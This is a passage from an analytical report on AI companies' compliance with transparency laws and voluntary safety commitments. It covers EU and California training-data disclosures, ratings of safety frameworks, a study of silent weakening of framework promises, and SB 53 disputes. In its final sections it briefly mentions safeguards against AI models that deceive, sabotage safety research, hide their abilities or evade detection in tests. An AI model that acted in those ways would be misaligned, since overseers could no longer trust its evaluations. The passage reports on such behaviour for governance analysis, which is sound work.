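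The four labelled summaries show that the template is usable. They came from organisations with limited resources, and Apertus filled in every field. Those organisations also had less to lose by disclosing than OpenAI or Google would, since several of them make openness part of their appeal and Bria advertises its licences. The companies with the most valuable secrets and the most copyright lawsuits had published nothing, as the cost model predicts.

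Much of what the AI Act requires won't turn up in a search like this, because providers don't have to publish their technical documentation or the information they give to firms that build on their models. So whether a company has published a good summary doesn't show how thoroughly it prepared the documents it keeps private.

### Four million cards

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, ran a much broader search, and theirs did extend past the date when fines became possible. They used Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and small demonstration apps, each of which can have a public page describing it, called a card. They searched more than 4.2 million cards, as they stood in September 2026, for the AI Act's name, abbreviation or number.

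The search returned 2,000 cards, and two people read every one. Many were unrelated to the law, partly because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. That left 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000.

Of these, 1,128 made some statement about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or two. Some owners declared that their model complied. Others wrote that users in the EU were responsible for following the law, or that the model might count as high-risk. The statements mostly dealt with who was responsible and seldom explained how anyone had complied, so they gave readers no starting point for checking. The researchers suggested that owners at least point to the part of their documentation that satisfies each requirement.

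One in 3,000 isn't a compliance rate, for much the same reason that 5% wasn't one in New York. Most of what people post on Hugging Face is probably not a general-purpose AI model, and free open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the duties. An owner can also publish everything the Act requires without mentioning the Act. The study is better evidence about the statements themselves. It isn't surprising that they were the most common response, since they take almost no effort to write and a sentence that makes the user responsible might seem to offer some legal protection.

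A few signs suggest that the law changed what people did. The owners of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 and cited the coming requirements as one reason. Other developers built tools for checking compliance, although nobody has tested how well they work.

Users could in principle help enforce the Act, because Hugging Face lets anyone open a public discussion about a model. The researchers found 15 discussions that alleged a violation, on a platform with several million repositories. In two cases the owner hid the complaint. One person started ten of the discussions, and other users reported that person for spam in three of them, which leaves about five ordinary complaints.

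### California's high-level summaries

AB 2013 produced a faster response from the big companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted training-data documents by the time *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the law in practice. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues had failed to find EU summaries from these three companies, among others. California's law applied at once, even to older systems, which may explain some of the difference. It also required much less, only a "high-level summary" in no set format. A company can meet that requirement with a page of general statements, whereas the EU uses a template in which an empty box is easy to notice.

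The California summary has to cover twelve items. It must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, when the developer collected the data, and when it first used them. It must explain how the data serve the system's purpose and how the developer cleaned or processed them. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it used synthetic data, and whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information.

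In its short document, OpenAI says that it uses "a variety of data sources, including publicly available data", as well as data from partners, users and human trainers. It also says that it uses synthetic data, which answers that item. On sources, the passage lists kinds of data without naming a dataset or an owner. The description would be just as true of nearly every large AI developer, so a reader learns almost nothing about OpenAI from it, though someone could defend it as high-level. OpenAI also says that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, which suggests that some remains.

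Google was more direct about personal information than about copyright. It stated that some of its datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or both. The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include protected material, and Google answered that its datasets "may include or reference" it. It added that it uses such material under licences or "pursuant to law", without saying which data it licensed and which it used because it believes no licence is necessary. That distinction is central to the copyright disputes over AI. Google also issued a single statement for all its generative AI, from advertising and search to YouTube and its Gemini models, so readers cannot tell which data went into which product.

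Anthropic's document was the most detailed of the three. The company tried to address every item and gave some account of how it acquires and processes data. But Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to lead to better practices.

### Three gaps

The law is partly to blame for this. Shen and colleagues identified three gaps between what transparency laws are supposed to provide and what they actually provide, and only one mainly concerns companies falling short of their duties.

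They call the first the specification gap, meaning that the required disclosures would not achieve the law's goals even if every company made them in full. A novelist may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book. Under AB 2013, she can learn at most that the data include copyrighted works. She needs a way to submit the book and get a yes or no, which no current transparency law requires. Building such a service would be harder than it sounds, since a dataset might contain a paraphrase, a translation or a few quoted pages.

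The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can make a company do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and under the unfair competition law the attorney general could seek at most $2,500 per violation, a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum fine. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because the company failed to disclose something, not because it used their work, and even then they could not collect penalties. A frank disclosure, however, might help someone sue for copyright infringement, where far more money is at stake. New York's employers faced the same choice over their audits, between risking a penalty if they didn't disclose and risking a lawsuit if they did.

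False disclosures would also be hard to catch. Someone who can only query a model can't confirm how many data points it was trained on, or whether the people in the data consented. Nutrition labels on food, to which campaigners often compare these laws, are much easier to check than training data, but even their record isn't very encouraging. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped verifying labels through random samples, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

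The last gap, the impact gap, is between publishing information and changing what companies do. Readers have to understand a disclosure, have a better alternative, and switch to it in large enough numbers to matter to the company. If every capable model learned from much the same internet data, there is no better alternative. Companies may also adapt in unhelpful ways. After a new American law on sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting an allergen is less likely to bring a penalty than missing one. Google's statement that its data "may" include copyrighted material protects the company in a similar way but tells readers little.

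### Trade secrets and the xAI lawsuit

Legislators deliberately made AB 2013 vague. The bill began in January 2024 as a consumer protection measure, and its backers in the legislature argued that Californians could not make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data went into them. Industry groups objected that the bill was technically unworkable, used unclear terms and threatened trade secrets. In response, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", accepted general ranges in place of exact counts, and limited the law to generative AI.

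This history helps OpenAI and Google, because the legislature considered requiring more and decided against it. A company that supplies a brief summary is arguably doing what lawmakers settled on. The history helps the companies less if they or their trade groups pressed for the weaker wording. Either way, the consumers the bill was supposed to inform learn very little.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, objected even to the weaker version. It sued in federal court in 2025, before the law took effect, and asked the court to block it. The company argued that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which protects property, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would hand competitors a roadmap to how xAI trains its models. It also argued that the law never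 makes clear how the information would help consumers, which would leave rivals as the real beneficiaries.

The second of these arguments is close to what Shen and colleagues say about the specification gap, although they want better disclosure and xAI wanted none. The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on what is disclosed. A detailed list of datasets, with the amount of each and how the company filtered it, could well save a competitor months of work. A competitor would probably gain little from learning that the data include copyrighted books, which most people in the industry already assume.

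Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google wrote so little, because Anthropic competes in the same market and presumably has secrets too, yet it published more. Secrecy may still explain some of the detail that all three left out. A regulator could test that explanation by asking for the missing detail in confidence, but AB 2013 requires only the public document.

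## Scores and version comparisons: AI companies' safety commitments

Large AI companies have published far more about safety than about their training data, so researchers can evaluate the content of safety documents as well as check whether they exist. Several groups have scored the companies' promises and disclosures, and one researcher has compared successive versions of the same policies to see which promises changed.

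### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave a company one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, with no partial credit.

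One of the promises was to empower "trust and safety teams". A company earned the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, for building trust and safety checks into the steps before a launch and letting these teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI missed this point, although no company had a higher total. A company with a strong team could also miss it if it published little about the team.

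OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Anthropic and Microsoft had the same score in the detailed results. The average was 52%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators.

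A company could score zero here and still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to secure them, not to publish how, and too much detail could help an attacker. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Some signatories also largely don't develop models and had little to protect. The 11 companies that scored zero could include careless ones, secretive ones and ones to which the promise hardly applied, and the scores don't show which are which.

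High scores can be misleading too. The average score for watermarking (marking AI-generated images, video and audio so that people can recognise them) was 92%, but nine of the 16 companies got all four points automatically because they had no models that produced such material. Several companies scored 37% overall, or 11 points out of 30. If four of those points were automatic, excluding them would leave 7 out of 26, or 27%.

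The companies had also promised to establish or join a forum for sharing information. All 16 got the point for this because they belonged to the US AI Safety Consortium, which a government agency set up. Fewer than half belonged to a forum that the researchers could confirm shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the government access to their models for risk assessment. Joining a consortium is the closest thing in the study to a compliance car, because it probably requires little of a company and satisfies the wording of the promise.

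Some companies with low scores may not have broken any promise, because the July 2023 text applied only to future, more powerful models. The version companies signed in September covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not the promises covered it.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. If two careful readers disagree about a quarter of the scores, a company could honestly think it had kept a promise when a critic thought it hadn't.

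The study can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, either. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and may already have been doing much of what they promised before they signed. Nobody required the signatories to report what they had done differently since signing.

### The safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had the more specific task of publishing a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks published by then. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Another six companies, including the French developer Mistral, had broken their promise to publish a framework rather than kept it minimally.

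The researchers drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each one from 0%, if the company didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it covered the subject as well as possible. A company that wrote "we may" got less credit than one that wrote "we will". The criteria fell into four areas that counted equally. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, with 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for reducing them and 49% for governance. OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

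These scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately set higher than anything the industry had achieved. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Anthropic reached a little under two-thirds of that, and the median company reached a third. Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to the five leading developers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside that group, and a company with weaker models can make ambitious promises that it may never have to act on.

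Almost no company described a way to look for risks it had not already thought of, and nine of the twelve scored zero on this. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction, was 6%. No company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

One expected sign of token compliance was a framework that described a company's decision-making well but stayed vague about what would stop a release. The scores partly support this. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without defining them. But across the frameworks as a whole, the median was 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis, so most companies were vague about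 both.

Stelling and colleagues suggested that the risk limits are vague because nobody yet knows how to set good ones for AI. That doesn't explain the gaps in governance, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Seven companies still scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was also zero. Anthropic did commit to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step without judging whether its models were safe.

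The scores assume that each company would do what it said, which was sometimes wrong. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. An early draft of the framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The timing is suspicious, but the limits were only in a draft, and xAI may have had other reasons to drop them.

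### Newer ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and much broader. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, from current harms to whistleblower protection. Anthropic got a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

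The grades depend partly on what the institute values. One of its 37 indicators was whether a company had endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Another was whether the company had answered the institute's own survey. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area, so a difference between two companies' grades may not be traceable to a particular failing. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

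| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, SaferAI 2025 | Safety framework, AI Safety Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 83% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Microsoft | 83% | 18% | Not graded |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the first column) | 80% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |
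| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

A company's score depends heavily on what the rating measures. Microsoft tied for first on the White House commitments, where it could earn a point for any published evidence of meeting a fairly general promise, but got only 18% when SaferAI compared its framework with nuclear and aviation practice. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's results because it made more explicit commitments about modelling risks and monitoring released models. The rating project AI Lab Watch, which also considered evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published frameworks but got a D- for them rather than the lowest grade, largely because of Chinese regulation.

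*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclosed about their main models, including training data and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall came from changes in the index. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, according to the index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But Meta, which had been scored before, fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The stricter indicators could explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it.

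Stanford University (2025) reported that the 13 companies fell into groups averaging about 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index finished in the middle. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that big companies try to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This would be token compliance with public opinion, since the index has no pass mark or penalties. But it is only a hypothesis, and companies that get similar legal advice and have similar secrets to protect might score similarly anyway.

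A score at one date can't show whether a company is becoming more or less committed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Testing this interpretation requires comparing the old and new versions of each company's commitments promise by promise.

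### Comparing one version with the next

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares versions of the safety frameworks from the seven companies that had published more than one. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each had become stronger, become weaker, disappeared or stayed the same. Zhu also recorded new commitments and those that had moved to another document.

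Rewording counted as a material change only if it altered what the company had committed to. Examples include replacing "will" with "may" or changing who performs a test, what triggers it or what happens if a model fails. Zhu then checked the company's account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. Zhu classed a change as announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if the account only mentioned the commitment or its group, and silent if it mentioned neither.

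The silent revision rate has a strict form and a lenient one:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

In this invented example, a company makes five material changes and publishes a changelog with two entries.

| Change to the framework | Entry in the changelog | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a safety committee | "We have created a safety committee" | Announced |
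| Tests models every six months instead of every three | "We have updated our testing schedule" | Partly announced |
| "Will" use outside testers becomes "may" | None | Silent |
| Drops a promise to tell the government about dangerous results | None | Silent |
| Lets fewer employees reach the model weights | None | Silent |

The strict rate is (3 + 1) ÷ 5, or 80%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The second entry is close to a real one. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, and changed this to every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but not that the discussions would be half as frequent.

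Zhu counted 392 material changes across the eight revisions that companies explained in some way. The companies didn't fully identify 64% of the changes and didn't mention 30% at all.

| Revision | Material changes | Not fully identified | Not mentioned at all | Share of changed commitments that got weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
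| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The last column leaves out new commitments and counts removed or relocated ones as weakened. The figures for Naver, a South Korean company, are less reliable than the others because only a summary of its first framework was public in English.

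xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, which together made 88 material changes. The measure therefore excludes the company that explained the least. If those changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the commitments. A changelog entry such as "we revised our security rules" might cover ten changes instead of one if the coder splits those rules into ten commitments. When Zhu counted sections of the documents instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

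### Did the frameworks get weaker?

Across all twelve revisions, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and 230 of them (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Only eight moved elsewhere, so excluding them makes little difference. The 230 also include 54 that became stronger in some ways and weaker in others, which Zhu counted as weaker. Excluding those 54 lowers the figure to 70%.

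Counting the 173 commitments the companies added, which the 75% leaves out, makes a much bigger difference. If every one of them made a framework stronger, weakenings were just under half of all material changes. So although existing promises mostly got weaker, the frameworks as a whole may not have.

Counting changes can't show whether a company's commitments became stronger overall, because some matter far more than others. Meta added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11, but one of the 11 was its response to a high-risk model, which went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change may be smaller than it sounds, because Meta still has to reduce the risk before it releases the model, and under the old version it also had to try. Even so, a new reporting duty would hardly make up for it.

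Some companies replaced precise limits with vague ones. Google DeepMind defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the next version, it changed the baseline to "historical rates" and removed the example of a doubling. The company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". xAI promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, then replaced that figure with a general statement about acceptable risk. The original limits were not necessarily good ones, but outsiders could have tried to check them.

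Anthropic's largest revision, in February 2026, is harder to judge. Anthropic explained at length why it made the most important change, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues cited this as an example of a transparent change. But Anthropic fully identified only 28 of the revision's 86 material changes in its explanation. For example, it didn't mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

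Anthropic had said less about an earlier weakening of the same promise. Its first framework committed it to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. In the second, from 2024, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and could use temporary safeguards that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Anthropic has since published marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for the one in February 2026.

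### Bad news and good news

Zhu found that companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

This difference disappears under the lenient measure. Companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, a gap that could easily be chance. But they announced 37% of weakenings only in part, compared with 22% of strengthenings. So companies seem to have mentioned the subject without saying that the promise had become weaker. There is no good evidence that they hid bad news by leaving it out altogether.

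The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The usual test gives a gap this large about a 2% chance of arising by luck, but it treats all 241 changes as independent, even though many came from the same revision and were described in the same changelog by the same people. It is encouraging that the gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven contained four or fewer strengthenings.

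A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to make the first pass at coding all 710 commitments, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but had also written the coding rules and proposed the hypothesis. No other person coded the documents independently. Having Anthropic's model assess Anthropic's promises is awkward, although the results don't look especially favorable to the company.

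The coders mostly agreed on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction, which was the least reliable judgement in the study.

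Earlier coding produced a similar gap, 75% against 50%, which suggests that the finding isn't just an accident of the last round. After the disputed cases were re-examined, the overall strict rate changed little, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The 30% is a rough figure until other people have coded the same documents.

### Decoupling or ordinary drafting

Whoever writes the changelog will naturally describe the changes they meant to make. Zhu compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which specialisation had prevented any part of the organisation from seeing the whole problem. A changelog written under similar conditions would omit many changes, but it should omit improvements about as often as retreats. Zhu thinks the gap between how the two are reported fits decoupling better, because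 an organisation keeping up appearances would describe its new safeguards clearly and its retreats vaguely.

The gap may have a more ordinary explanation, as Zhu accepts. The people who write these accounts may be proud of what they have added, and a new committee is easier to describe in one line than a slightly looser testing rule. Companies also don't always soften bad news. Meta described the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in its changelog in almost exactly those words.

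A larger difficulty is that decoupling means a gap between a company's policy and what it does, whereas Zhu compared one public policy with another. Weakening a promise could narrow that gap. If a company was never going to pause while its rivals carried on, removing the promise to pause made its framework more accurate. Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision partly in these terms, saying it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

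Competition explains some of the retreat. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind gave itself room to consider competitors' risks that September, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. This order is roughly what competitive pressure would produce. But Anthropic's previous framework already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, so it can't simply have been following the others.

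SB 53 may also have had some influence, since it gives companies a reason to promise less, but Zhu's figures don't show an obvious effect. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards, while the strict silent revision rate rose from 60% to 67%. With so few revisions in either period, neither change is much evidence. Companies also knew the law was coming and could have revised their frameworks early.

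Showing decoupling itself requires comparing a company's policy with what the company did. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card is one example, at least for that promise. The Future of Life Institute's assessment of Meta provides another. It considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could make the people the policy was supposed to protect less willing to speak up.

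## Case reports: the first year of California's frontier AI law

Before 2026, an AI company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. Since January, SB 53 has let California's attorney general sue a large developer for it.

The law did not look demanding. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the companies it covered were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Shortly before passing the bill, legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

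Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to comply with the law, even though the big developers already had safety frameworks and using those would have been easiest.

### Two documents each

Anthropic has published its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the law would formalise what it and many other companies already did, and gave this policy as its own example. But on 19 December 2025 it released a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it planned to comply with the law. Anthropic said the new document would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while the older policy would stay voluntary and describe what it considered best practice.

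The legal document covers a longer list of risks than the thresholds in the voluntary policy do. According to Anthropic, it deals with cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in important fields.

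Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains some fairly specific promises. The company commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and showing the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and it redacts the report so heavily that readers can't judge the risk, it must show an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. It also promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with such a model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

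In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher called the Frontier Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises and has accused several of breaking them.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It wrote the document for both the California law and the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its existing Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where the company's practices went beyond the law.

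OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says in its introduction that it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control, for example, if it can do complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is easier to deal with by monitoring a model after release.

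OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't define "acceptable" or say which safeguards each tier requires. It uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" consult outside experts.

The Preparedness Framework is stricter than the legal document in at least one respect, since a "high" rating for cybersecurity triggers particular safeguards. But it is also narrower, because OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised the framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The legal document covers manipulation again, but only in general terms.

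### Compliance car or careful drafting?

These documents resemble compliance cars in some ways. The companies wrote them for the places that required them, and left many of their more specific promises in policies that the attorney general may be unable to enforce. Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It did so openly, but the promise was in its voluntary policy, and SB 53 probably had no bearing on the change.

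Companies also have good reasons to write a separate document. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths, injuries and dollars, whereas Anthropic uses the term for threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The law also requires companies to address ten topics, some of which their older policies may have covered briefly or not at all. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had published a template for the EU's code with tiers for each of the four risk categories that OpenAI later used. A company that followed the template to satisfy both California and Europe would end up with something like OpenAI's document even if it took safety very seriously.

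Flexibility is another reason to keep the voluntary policy separate from the legal framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between February and July 2026. If that policy were its legal framework, it would have to publish and justify every material change within 30 days. Anthropic already publishes a changelog, so this would add little work. The bigger worry is that its lawyers might remove the experimental parts if the attorney general could sue over every sentence, leaving one thin document instead of a thin one and a detailed one.

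But the separation may not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That description fits the voluntary policies too. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the legal one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that this makes both binding. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

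People drove compliance cars, but a legal framework has a similar practical use only if the company uses it to make decisions. The accusations against OpenAI are useful for examining whether a company does so.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its legal framework. OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards at that rating against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

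OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it believed were reasonable proxies.

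Several critics thought the wording was clear. They included Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Neither was neutral, but anyone can check their argument against the framework. The timing also looks bad for OpenAI, which clarified the promise in the report that accompanied the model. It could have amended the framework beforehand, which would have given critics much less to object to.

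OpenAI might have no defence in court if its interpretation was sincere but wrong. SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not for breaking a framework. Sincerity might still reduce the fine, which depends on how severe the violation was.

In July, Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI models involved in a later incident had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy. The July incident makes OpenAI's tests for autonomy more important, but it doesn't settle the February dispute, because it involved newer models.

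### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, by releasing the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. By then OpenAI had its Frontier Governance Framework but had not published a risk tier for any of these models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the models' system cards did not mention the tiers.

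OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it again called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's cybersecurity risk "critical", the highest level. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements.

The wording helps OpenAI to some extent. The company promised to use the tiers only where "appropriate and practicable", and it did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. Forlini described OpenAI as committed to assigning tiers in all four categories, but OpenAI had no tiers for manipulation.

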